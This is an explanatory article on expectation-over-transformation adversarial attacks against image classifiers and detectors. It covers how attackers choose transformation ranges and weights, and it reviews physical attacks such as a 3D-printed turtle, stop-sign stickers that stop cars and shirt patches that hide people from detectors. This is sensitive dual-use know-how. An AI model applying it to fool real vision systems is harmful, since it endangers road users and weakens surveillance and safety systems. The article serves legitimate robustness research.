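# Choosing the transformation distribution in expectation-over-transformation attacks

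## How an expectation-over-transformation attack works

An expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attack produces a single image, printed pattern or coloured object that a computer-vision model misidentifies from many viewpoints. The attacker simulates the conditions under which a camera might photograph the object, such as turned a little, further away or in poorer light, and adjusts the pattern until the model errs on average over all of them. Anish Athalye and his co-workers introduced the method in 2017, and it remains in common use. *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on evaluating adversarial patches (printed patterns that fill one region of an object or scene), describes it as the usual way to handle changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance.

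A transformation here is any function that turns the attacker's original pattern into the image the model receives. It may be a rotation, a change of brightness or the full rendering of a 3D object. The attacker must choose which transformations to simulate, over what ranges and with what weights, and the method does not guarantee that the pattern will work under other conditions.

### Adversarial examples, gradients and the budget

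*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier here is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters.

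With that access the attacker can compute a gradient, which gives how fast the probability of the wanted label rises as the value of each colour channel in each pixel increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the network's weights, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient only to decide whether each pixel should go up or down, and then shifts all the pixels at once (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*).

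Tiny changes to the pixels of an image can change a classifier's label because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a model that multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the total therefore grows with $n$ while each input still moves by only $\epsilon$, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for much the same arithmetic to apply. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, they changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda.

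That $\epsilon$ is a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the altered image may differ from the original. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye enforces this limit with a loop that moves the image a small step along the gradient of the target label's log-probability, then clips every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. He runs it on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, with a photograph of a cat, the target "guacamole" and a budget of 2/255 per pixel. His printed loss values correspond to a probability for "guacamole" of about 1.5% after ten steps and 99% after a hundred. The attack no longer works when he rotates the finished image by 22.5 degrees.

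### Why one view was not enough

Before EOT, some researchers found this fragility reassuring. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) cropped adversarial images around the object before classifying them. The images were never printed or photographed. AlexNet, one of three networks they tried, ranked the true label among its five most probable for 78% of clean images, under 1% of perturbed images, and 78% of perturbed images after cropping. They hypothesized that the networks could still recognize a shifted object because they had learned from objects at many positions and scales, but that nothing in training kept a shifted perturbation effective. They also attacked a cropped image directly, which worked, and then undid the attack with a different crop.

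The recovery looks larger than it should because Luo and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that would change the answer, so even a slight weakening could undo the attack. When they instead fixed the perturbation at a size people could barely see, the crops improved accuracy by only 30 to 40%.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed A4 prints of adversarial stop signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Of the images that fooled the model as files, they measured the share that the model got right after printing and photographing, which they called the "destruction rate". For an iterative attack on the object detector YOLO, the rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. When they used the fast gradient sign method against a separate traffic-sign classifier, the rate fell from 70% to 22%, so the attack worked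 better from farther away, probably because that perturbation was coarser and survived the loss of detail.

The data are limited, since the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres and the evidence on angle comes from one small test with a poster. Lu and colleagues nonetheless concluded that, because a car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, a majority vote over the frames would correct the few bad ones. They asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions, and suggested that adversarial examples might otherwise be a "curiosity".

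About a week after these reassuring results, Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary adversarial examples break easily, since enlarging one by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. But the paper also presented images that keep their wrong label across a wide range of scales and rotations. Luo and Lu had both tested patterns optimized for one view at a time. Their results hold for such patterns but don't show what an attacker could do by optimizing for many views.

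In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) compared three ways of making a cat image adversarial at every zoom level from 1x to 5x. Optimizing the unscaled image produced a pattern that worked only at 1x. Optimizing over copies at 1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x produced one that worked at those levels but failed between them. Optimizing over zoom levels drawn at random from the whole range produced an image that kept its wrong label across that range.

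### The objective, term by term

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, in a longer paper also called *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the general method that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. The attacker looks for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

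Here $x$ is the original image or surface texture, and $T$ is the sampling distribution, the probability distribution from which the attack draws transformations. A draw $t$ might be "rotate by 12 degrees and darken slightly", and $t(x')$ is the image that reaches the model. $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns to the target label $y_t$ (the subscript stands for "target", not the transformation). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $T$, so a transformation that is drawn twice as often counts twice as much.

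Averaging the logarithm of the target label's probability, rather than the probability itself, favours patterns that work tolerably in every view over patterns that work perfectly in only half of them. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.5 in each of two equally likely views, and another gives it 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in the other. The average probability is 0.5 for both, but the average logarithm is about −0.69 for the first pattern and −2.31 for the second. A pattern can still fail completely in a rare view with little effect on the average.

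The penalty term keeps the pattern close to the original. The distance $d$ compares the two images after the transformation, so it measures only differences that appear in the simulated photograph. Athalye and colleagues compute $d$ in LAB, a colour space in which equal numerical distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the attack penalises these differences. Raising it makes the pattern less noticeable but can make the attack fail. For rendered objects, Athalye and colleagues tried four preset values of $\lambda$ for each combination of object and target.

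### One optimization step

The average over $T$ has no closed form, because it would require running the network on every possible view. The attack estimates it from a handful of draws (ten per step in Athalye's tutorial). One step goes as follows:

1. Draw several transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$ at random from $T$.
2. Apply each of them to the current pattern $x'$ and to the original $x$.
3. Run the model on each transformed pattern, record the log-probability of the target label, and subtract $\lambda$ times the distance between the transformed pattern and the transformed original.
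4. Backpropagate each of these scores through the network to the pixels of the transformed image, and on through the transformation to $x'$ itself.
5. Average the $n$ gradients.
6. Move $x'$ a small distance in the direction of the averaged gradient.
7. Clip $x'$ to values that an image can hold, usually between 0 and 1.

The attack makes new draws at the next step. Averaging gradients is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, provided that the choice of $T$ does not depend on $x'$.

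In Athalye and Sutskever's 2017 cat-and-guacamole loop, clipping also enforced a hard budget $\epsilon$. The penalty form has no such budget, so the pattern can move far from the original if the gain in log-probability outweighs the penalty.

EOT differs from an ordinary attack in the fourth item's backward pass through the transformation. If $t$ rotates the image by 12 degrees, the network's gradient is with respect to the rotated image's pixels, so the attack must rotate the gradient back by 12 degrees before using it to update $x'$. The transformation must therefore have a usable derivative, as rotation, scaling, shifting and brightness changes do.

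### Textures on solid objects

A solid object, unlike a flat print, shows different sides as the viewpoint changes. Athalye and colleagues handle this by treating the whole rendering process as the transformation $t$. The attacker controls the texture, meaning the colours on the surface of a three-dimensional model. The transformation places the model in some pose, at some distance and against some background, and computes the resulting picture.

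Rendering sounds hard to differentiate, but once the pose is fixed, the picture depends on the texture in a simple way. Each pixel of the picture shows either the background or a blend of a few neighbouring points of the texture. If $x$ is the texture written out as a long list of numbers, the picture is

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

where each row of the matrix $M$ gives the recipe for one pixel and $b$ supplies the background. Nearly all the entries of $M$ are zero, so the computation is cheap. Simulated lighting fits the same form, since brightening the picture multiplies $M$ and $b$ by a factor or adds a constant to $b$.

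The backward pass multiplies the network's gradient by the transpose of $M$, which passes each pixel's gradient back to the texture points that contributed to that pixel. A texture point hidden in a given pose has only zeros in its column of $M$, so it gets no gradient from that draw. A turtle's belly, for example, changes only when the attack draws poses that show it, so a pattern meant to work from all viewpoints needs draws from all around the object.

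Newer work models the optics in more detail. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) says that recent differentiable renderers have closed much of the gap between simulation and photograph, though it says this to introduce a different problem, the transfer of patterns from one model to another.

### Sampling, test and deployment distributions

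The objective contains one distribution, $T$, but judging an EOT attack involves three. The attacker draws transformations from the sampling distribution during optimization. The experimenter then scores the finished pattern on views from the test distribution. The deployment distribution is the mix of angles, distances, lighting and lenses under which real cameras photograph the object, and nobody specifies it in advance.

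In simulated experiments, the test transformations are normally new random draws from the sampling distribution. This is a useful check because optimization uses a finite number of transformations, and a pattern may work on those but fail on similar ones. The image that worked at exactly five zoom levels would have failed this test.

Fresh draws still come from the attacker's own simulator, however, so they never include conditions that the simulator leaves out. They also can't expose differences between the simulated transformation and the real effects of the printer, light and camera, because the same modelling error is present in both the optimization and the test. Suppose a pattern succeeds on 96% of fresh draws, and 30% of real views lie outside the sampled ranges. Even if the simulation were perfect for the other 70%, the real success rate could be anywhere from 67% (total failure outside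 the ranges) to 97% (total success there). The test score can't narrow this interval, and any modelling error widens it.

The 2018 version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* states that EOT gives no guarantee for observations outside the chosen distribution, and it calls its model of rendering and photography a crude approximation.

Printing can change which attacks work best. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), the most effective attacks on digital ballot images limited either the largest change to any pixel or the root-sum-square of all changes. After printing and scanning, attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes did best against three of the four models. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports a loss from printing and scanning of 4 percentage points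 for one white-box attack and 39.6 for an attack that works without gradients. Neither paper uses EOT, but their results show that an attack's digital score can be a poor guide to how well it works after printing.

### What Athalye and colleagues measured

The main 2018 results for images and rendered objects come from new samples from the transformation distribution, which for flat images included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction. The results for printed objects come from photographs. In every row, success means that the classifier, Inception v3, returned the specific label that the attack targeted.

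| Pattern | Views scored | Origin of the views | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs from ImageNet | 1,000 per image | fresh draws from the sampling distribution | 96.4% on average |
| 200 rendered objects | 100 per object | fresh draws from the sampling distribution | 83.4% on average |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | a person moving around the object | 82% |
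| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | a person moving around the object | 59% |

The average success rate describes the flat images fairly well. In an earlier workshop version by Athalye and colleagues, the worst of the thousand images has a success rate of 80.1%. Success rates vary far more among the 100 rendered objects in the workshop version. They average 84.0%, but at least one object never produced its target label in its hundred test views. The sample renderings include a baseball with the target label "Airedale", which the classifier gives a probability of 94% and 96% in two poses but 6% and 18% in two others.

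The classifier labeled the unperturbed turtle and baseball correctly in every test photograph, so the pattern caused the errors. It still recognized the altered turtle in 2% of photographs and the altered baseball in 10%. In another 16% and 31%, respectively, it gave a wrong label other than the target, often one close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball. An attacker who only wanted the baseball to go unrecognized would have succeeded in 90% of photographs. labsix's own announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), overstated these results by claiming that the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle".

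Two objects are too few to show that leaving the simulator caused the drop from 83.4% in simulation to 59% for the baseball. Their textures came from separate optimization runs, with simulated lighting, camera noise and printing errors added to the sampling distribution, and baseballs were already erratic in simulation. The photographs also weren't sampled from a defined distribution. Athalye and colleagues explain in a footnote that the viewpoints came from walking around the objects and moving them up and down, so they don't call them random. The 82% and 59% are exact for those two hundred photographs, but a different photographer in a different room could have obtained quite different rates.

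## What is chosen: kinds of transformation, ranges and weights

Athalye and colleagues used a wider sampling distribution for the printed turtle and baseball than for rendered objects. Specifying such a distribution means choosing which kinds of transformation to include, the range of each parameter, the weight given to each value in that range, and whether the parameters vary independently. The order in which the simulation applies the transformations also affects the image that reaches the model.

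### The four parts of the choice

A sampled transformation is usually a chain of simple operations, each with its own parameter, such as an angle, a scale or a brightness factor. For $k$ operations it has the form

$$t_\theta = t^{(k)}_{\theta_k} \circ \cdots \circ t^{(1)}_{\theta_1}, \qquad \theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k) \sim p$$

where the operation furthest to the right acts first. The kinds of transformation are the operations in the chain. The range of a parameter is the interval on which the probability density $p$ is above zero, and the weights are the values of $p$ inside that interval. The parameters vary independently if $p$ is a product of separate densities, $p(\theta) = \prod_i p_i(\theta_i)$. Drawing a long distance then makes neither a steep angle nor heavy noise any more likely.

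Leaving out a kind of transformation is the same as giving it a range of zero width. For example, an attack that never samples rotations optimizes the pattern only for an upright orientation.

Most published chains combine geometric changes, changes of light and colour, and sensor noise. The same name can stand for different operations. "Rotation", for example, can mean turning a flat image in its own plane, as when someone tilts the camera, or turning a solid object in space, which brings new sides into view. An affine transformation (any mix of rotation, scaling, shear and shift) keeps parallel lines parallel, so it can only approximate perspective, which makes the far edge of a sign look shorter than the near edge.

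Some attacks add operations for a particular surface. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, designed a patch for T-shirts that hides the wearer from a person detector, and they simulate the folds in the cloth. For each crease they pick a random point on the patch and a vector through it, then shift every pixel along the vector. The shift is the vector's length multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{q^2}{w^2 + h^2}$$

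where $q$ is the pixel's distance from the line of the crease, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the patch. Pixels on the line move the full length. If a crease runs down the middle of a square patch, parallel to its sides, the pixels at the outer edges still move 87.5% as far. One such crease therefore mostly shifts the patch and bends it only slightly.

### The order of the operations

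The order of two operations can change the resulting image, even when their parameters stay the same. For example, suppose a pixel has value 0.4, the light factor is 2.0 and the added brightness is 0.15, all within the ranges that Athalye and colleagues used for printed objects. Multiplying first gives 0.95, while adding first gives 1.10, which exceeds the maximum pixel value of 1. If the simulation clips the value to 1, the pixel gets no gradient from that draw, because small changes to it no longer affect the result.

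The order of noise and scaling also matters. A camera's sensor adds noise after distance has already shrunk the object in the image. If a simulation instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and then shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of four by four pixels, the noise that reaches the model has a standard deviation of only 0.025.

The chain must also specify which parts of the scene move together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe attacks on stop signs that place the patch on the sign, resize the sign, and then paste it into a background, so the patch and sign always shrink by the same factor. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, use an alignment function in their attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), to turn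 the perturbation whenever the sign turns.

Guesmi and colleagues instead transform only the patch. They list rotation as a way to simulate the camera, but a tilted camera would tilt the wearer along with the patch. Rotating the patch alone is closer to simulating a shirt that hangs crooked.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) adapt this method to models that classify whether an image shows a person. They state part of the order explicitly, saying that each step adds a single crease to the patch after the other transformations.

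### Published settings and the reasons for them

The table below gives the sampling distributions from four papers. The first three columns, from Athalye and colleagues, cover flat images, rendered objects and printed objects. The fourth combines the patches of Guesmi and colleagues and Cools and colleagues, whose values are nearly the same. The last is from *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which attacks traffic-sign classifiers with a thin patch around the edge of the sign. A dash means the published list of transformations has no entry of that kind.

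| Parameter | Flat images | Rendered objects | Printed objects | Clothing patches | Sign-edge patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±22.5° | any, in space | any, in space | ±20° | ±15° |
| Scale | 0.9–1.4 | – | – | 0.25–1.25 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Camera distance | – | 2.5–3.0 | 2.5–3.0 | – | – |
| Position | anywhere in bounds | ±0.05 | ±0.05 | random (2025 paper) | – |
| Affine or shear | – | – | – | 0.7 | – |
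| Added brightness | ±0.05 | – | ±0.15 | ±0.1 | – |
| Brightness factor | – | – | 0.5–2.0 | – | 0.8–1.2 |
| Contrast factor | – | – | – | 0.8–1.2 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Colour error per channel | – | – | ±0.15, then or before a factor of 0.7–1.3 | – | – |
| Noise | standard deviation 0–0.1 | – | standard deviation 0–0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Background | – | one solid colour | one solid colour | photographs | photographs |

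The scale and distance rows are easier to compare as ratios of the largest view to the smallest. That ratio is 5 for the clothing patches, 1.56 for the flat images and 1.22 for the sign patches. It is about 1.2 for the rendered and printed objects, because the camera distance ranges from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The draws used to make the turtle's texture therefore covered every orientation but only a narrow range of distances.

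None of the four papers gives a reason for these numbers. Athalye and colleagues say their general aim for flat images is to approximate the realistic distortions of printing a picture and photographing it. They say they simulate printing errors because colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next. Their appendix lists the limits without explanation, so a reader can't tell whether 22.5° came from a measurement, a trial run or a guess.

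Guesmi and colleagues note what each range represents, such as scale for distance and brightness for illumination, and Cools and colleagues do much the same. Cools and colleagues adopted the earlier paper's method, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the values suit real conditions. The papers differ in small details. For the affine transformation, Guesmi and colleagues give "0.7" with no unit, which Cools and colleagues read as a shear of up to 0.7 in either direction, enough to make a vertical edge lean by 35°.

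Ji and colleagues don't justify their transformation ranges, although they do justify other settings. They tie the permitted colour difference between patch and sign to a standard scale of visible differences, and they explain that averaging over four transformations per step is a compromise between robustness and the amount of computation. Their scale range of 0.9 to 1.1 is far narrower than the threefold range of distances, 0.5 to 1.5 metres, from which they photographed the printed signs. They cropped the photographs around the signs, which removes most of the difference in size but can't restore the detail lost at longer distances.

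Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier attacks on driving systems, whose ranges they describe as hyperparameters set "without any reasons". They derive their own range of distances from the car's behaviour. The near limit is the minimum braking distance, because a car that first detects the sign any later can't stop in time anyway. The far limit is roughly the greatest distance at which the detector sometimes finds an unaltered sign. Others can check the reasoning for each limit, but the limits hold only for one combination of speed, brakes and detector.

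### Weights inside the range

Two distributions with the same range can favour very different views. In the distribution for printed objects, the light factor is uniform between 0.5 and 2.0, so two-thirds of the draws brighten the picture and one-third darken it. A distribution uniform in the logarithm of the factor would split them evenly, because halving and doubling the light are equal and opposite changes on a log scale.

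"Any" rotation is similarly ambiguous. If the simulation draws the camera's latitude around an object uniformly from −90° to 90°, one-third of the draws lie within 30° of directly above or below, although those directions make up only 13% of the sphere. Optimizing on these draws would use much of the texture's capacity for the top and the underside. Athalye and colleagues don't state in their appendix how they parameterized rotation, so their weights on different sides of the turtle are unknown.

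The effect is larger when a camera approaches an object. For example, a camera might move at constant speed from 50 metres to 5 metres, recording frames at a steady rate. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so we can write it as $s = 5/d$, which runs from 0.1 at 50 metres to 1 at 5 metres. Then $s$ is below 0.2 whenever the camera is more than 25 metres away, which is 25 of the 45 metres travelled, or about 56% of the frames. If an attacker samples $s$ uniformly between 0.1 and 1, only 11% of the draws are below 0.2. Half the draws are above 0.55, but only 9% of the frames are.

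To find the matching density, note that the share of frames recorded by the time the object reaches size $s$ is the distance covered so far divided by 45:

$$F(s) = \frac{50 - 5/s}{45}, \qquad p(s) = F'(s) = \frac{1}{9s^2}$$

Sampling the size uniformly gives a density of 1.11 everywhere. The real density is 11.1 at the smallest size and 0.11 at the largest, so uniform sampling underweights the most distant view tenfold and overweights the nearest tenfold. This can reverse the choice between two patterns. If one pattern works only above size 0.2 and another only below it, the first scores higher under the uniform objective, 89% to 11%, but the second succeeds in more of the frames, 56% to 44%. Drawing the distance uniformly and computing the size from it would remove the error.

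Wang and colleagues derive the same $1/s^2$ law from the geometry of a pinhole camera. The car's speed and the camera's frame rate only multiply the density by a constant, so they don't change the law. The sign's size in each frame followed this law when they drove a simulated car past a stop sign 30 times at 25 mph. They also ran a recent attack's size-sampling routine 30,000 times and found a roughly uniform distribution, as its design implies.

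The law assumes constant speed, but a car that brakes for the sign records many more frames at close range. Frame counts may also be the wrong weights for a question about safety. Wang and colleagues give a braking distance of about 15 metres at 30 mph, which corresponds to a size of one-third in the worked example. Uniform sampling would place 74% of its draws above that size, where missing the sign no longer affects whether the car can stop.

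To test weights and range separately, Wang and colleagues regenerated patterns for three pairings of attack and detector, one using RP2 and two using a later attack, FTE. They printed each sign, filmed it with a phone at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and ran the detectors on the video. The table shows how often, on average, the detector missed the sign within the distances that matter for stopping.

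| Attack and detector | Original | New weights only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 54.7% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 36.4% | 37.8% | 65.6% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 57.4% |

The last two columns show that replacing uniform weights with $1/s^2$ weights over the new range raised the miss rate by 18, 28 and 22 percentage points. Over the old range, the same change raised it by 22 points for RP2 but only about 3 for each FTE pattern. This may be because $1/s^2$ puts most of the weight at the small end of the range, so the weights help less when the lower limit is badly placed. In the worked example, starting at 100 metres instead of 50 would put over half the draws beyond 50 metres, where a detector may miss even an unaltered sign.

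The gains of 3 points are too small to mean much when each cell comes from one printed pattern, but adding the new weights to the new range gave an improvement in all three pairings. In simulated drives based on these detection rates, the car failed to stop at the line in an average of about 20% of runs with the new weights alone, 28% with the new range alone and 70% with both. Each average covers six combinations of attack and speed, with ten runs per combination.

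Weights also affect a finished pattern's score. Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 71.2% for the original RP2 pattern against YOLO v2, an equal-weight average over nine distance bands. The average over the four nearest bands is 35%. In the five bands beyond 20 metres the success rate is essentially 100%, but the detector found none of the unaltered signs there either. Eykholt and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a view only if the classifier recognizes the clean sign from the same distance and angle.

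### Parameters that vary together

Athalye et al. and Ji et al. draw their parameters independently, which is easy to program and needs no data beyond the range of each parameter. On a road, though, many conditions are linked, such as distance and viewing angle. A sign 3 metres to the side of the camera's path appears 3° off-centre from 50 metres down the road and 31° off-centre from 5 metres. If an attack samples distances from 5 to 50 metres and angles from 0° to 31° independently and uniformly, 38% of its draws combine a distance over 25 metres with an angle over 10°, which never happens on that path.

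Drawing transformation parameters independently can produce impossible views, which waste draws and may force the pattern to satisfy conditions that don't matter. It can also make harsh combinations too rare. Cameras tend to produce noisier pictures in dim light, but with independent draws the darkest fifth of the light range and the noisiest fifth of the noise range coincide only 4% of the time, compared with 20% if they always occurred together.

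Eykholt and colleagues linked angle to distance in their tests of road signs. They photographed each sign at angles up to 60° from 5 feet, up to 30° from 10 feet, and up to 15° from 15 and 20 feet, and only head-on from further away. These 15 combinations resemble an approach to a roadside sign more closely than a full grid of distances and angles would. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier video tests for moving the camera straight towards the sign and turning the sign to imitate other angles.

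### Simulated ranges or photographs of the real object

All the distributions in the first table are parametric, meaning that formulas with adjustable numbers generate the views. An empirical distribution consists of photographs of the real object, and each draw picks one. For RP2, which uses both, Eykholt and colleagues photographed road signs from different distances and angles and in different lighting, then applied random crops, brightness changes and spatial transformations by computer. They argue that physical conditions are complex and that synthetic transformations "may miss physical effects".

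Photographs record the real light, lens and background, so nobody has to model them. They also keep linked conditions together, since a distant sign in a photograph is small, slightly blurred and seen from a plausible angle. The photographer's choices set the weights. If someone takes as many pictures from 5 metres as from 50, whether the set is biased towards some distances depends on how the positions are spaced. Frames taken at regular intervals from a car moving at constant speed would have the $1/s^2$ weights automatically.

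These photographs are taken before the pattern exists, and the attack adds it to each one digitally, so they don't show how its ink will reflect light. Eykholt and colleagues partly address this with a separate penalty on colours that a printer can't reproduce. If the alignment function adjusts only the geometry, a pattern pasted into a photograph taken at dusk would also keep its daylight colours.

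The main burden of using real photographs is labour. Covering five distances, five angles and four kinds of light takes 100 photographs of one object, and the pattern must be aligned with each of them. For an adversarial T-shirt, Wang and colleagues filmed video segments of around 200 frames and marked four corner points by hand to place the patch, which comes to about 800 points per segment if every frame needs its own. Athalye and colleagues object that this work may be expensive or even infeasible for many objects, and that the approach has no clear extension to solid objects, where no simple mapping connects the texture to the photograph. A parametric renderer can produce unlimited new views of a solid object such as a turtle, but it takes computing time and omits any effects that its formulas don't model.

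Parametric distributions and sets of photographs also differ in coverage. A parametric distribution fills its ranges continuously, while a set of photographs has gaps, and a pattern can fail in such gaps, as the cat image optimized at five zoom levels showed. Sharif and colleagues' 2016 attack on face recognition, which used printed eyeglass frames, had narrow coverage. According to Athalye and colleagues, it optimized the frames over a fixed set of portrait photographs, all taken head-on. Eykholt and colleagues likewise describe its conditions as stable, with little variation in pose, distance or light. Such a set can be enough for a camera that always photographs its subject from the same place, but it provides no evidence about other views.

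With RP2's wider mixture of photographs and synthetic changes, one sticker pattern got a stop sign classified as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary views and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. These tests don't isolate the photographs' contribution, since the pattern came from the whole mixture. For the stationary tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand to match the clean photographs used in the attack. When they cropped the pictures pseudo-randomly instead, the same pattern's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, even though the mixture had included random crops. Measured distributions, such as the one in the traffic-sign benchmark REAP, fall between photographs and purely synthetic changes because they estimate a simulation's parameters from real photographs.

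## How wider ranges change attack success

When a transformation range is widened, the same pixels and perturbation budget have to work across more views. A colour change that helps when a sign faces the camera may do little when the sign is turned by 40°, and may even push the model back towards the correct label. How much the extra views reduce attack success depends on how similar they are to one another.

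### A linear model of the cost

Suppose the attack samples $n$ views with equal weight, and small changes to the pattern have linear effects on the target label's score. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of that score in view $i$ with respect to the pattern, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $g_i \cdot \delta$. Assume that every gradient has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1, the same change works best in every view. If $\rho$ is 0, the best change for one view has no effect on the score in the others, and if $\rho$ is negative, it lowers their scores. The budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$.

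With one view, the best perturbation points along $g_1$ and gains $\epsilon$. With $n$ views, the average gain is $\bar g \cdot \delta$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient, so the best perturbation points along $\bar g$ and gains $\epsilon \lVert \bar g \rVert$. The squared length of $\bar g$ has $n$ terms equal to 1 and $n(n-1)$ cross terms equal to $\rho$, all divided by $n^2$. The gain per view is therefore

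$$\epsilon \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Every view gets this same gain because every $g_i$ makes the same angle with the average. The table shows the result for $\rho = 0.2$, chosen for illustration.

| Views | Gain per view | Budget needed to keep the one-view gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00\epsilon$ | $1.0\epsilon$ |
| 2 | $0.77\epsilon$ | $1.3\epsilon$ |
| 5 | $0.60\epsilon$ | $1.7\epsilon$ |
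| 20 | $0.49\epsilon$ | $2.0\epsilon$ |
| no limit | $0.45\epsilon$ | $2.2\epsilon$ |

The first few views cause most of the loss, and the gain never falls below $\epsilon\sqrt{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.8$ this limit is $0.89\epsilon$, so adding any number of similar views reduces the gain only slightly. With $\rho = 0$ the gain shrinks towards zero as views are added. Sampling more angles within ±5° mostly adds near-copies of the same view, while extending the range to ±60° adds views that may have little in common with the first.

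In this model, a pattern optimized for one of five views gains $1.0\epsilon$ in that view and $0.2\epsilon$ in each of the other four, an average of $0.36\epsilon$. A pattern optimized for all five gains $0.6\epsilon$ in every view, so the wider range lowers the maximum gain but raises the average.

An attack succeeds in a view if the gain is large enough to change the label. If every view requires a gain of $0.5\epsilon$, the general pattern succeeds in all five views and the specialized one in one. If every view requires $0.8\epsilon$, the general pattern fails in all five and the specialized one still succeeds in one. Widening the range can raise success from 20% to 100% or reduce it to zero, depending on the budget.

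Real attacks differ from the model. Networks are only roughly linear, so the gradients change as the pattern does. Neighbouring views have more similar gradients than widely separated ones, and an object that is far away or steeply turned covers so few pixels that its gradient may be very small. Pictures of a turtle's back and belly depend on separate parts of the texture, so a limit on each pixel lets the attack perturb each part independently, whereas in the model both parts share one total budget. The model also assumes that the attack finds the best perturbation, which an attack using a few random draws per step may not do.

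*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes two problems with optimizing a texture from many viewpoints. Similar gradients add up to an oversized step that destabilizes the optimization, and conflicting gradients partly or wholly cancel. The paper proposes processing the hardest viewpoints first and removing from each later gradient any part that lies in the directions already covered. Later views then can't undo the first-order gains of earlier ones, so the method favours the hard views when the budget can't satisfy them all.

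### Rotation, size and position of a flat patch

*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) optimized patches on restricted ranges and then tested them on the full range, because an attacker can decide how to make and place a patch but can't control where the camera will be.

They attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with full access to the model. They picked 100 ImageNet labels at random as targets and optimized a patch for each with the 2017 method of Brown and colleagues, which averages over background images as well as transformations. To score a patch, they pasted it into 512 test images, drew a transformation from the full range for each image, and measured how often the model returned the target label.

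To test rotation, Fendley and colleagues kept the patch's size fixed and its position random. They drew in-plane rotations from $-\theta$ to $\theta$, increased $\theta$ in steps of 36°, and measured attack success at angles around the full circle. Patches optimized over wider ranges had lower peak success but higher average success. The paper gives these results only as curves, without a table of values.

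Fendley and colleagues suggest that small regions of the patch that suit different angles compete with one another, because the attack computes its loss on rotated copies but always updates the patch in its upright orientation. Over a wide range, the optimization would then favour regions that work moderately well at many angles, at the expense of performance at any particular angle. They call this one possible explanation and ran no experiment to test it. The linear model produces the same lower peak and higher average without assuming anything about regions, so the curves alone can't confirm their explanation.

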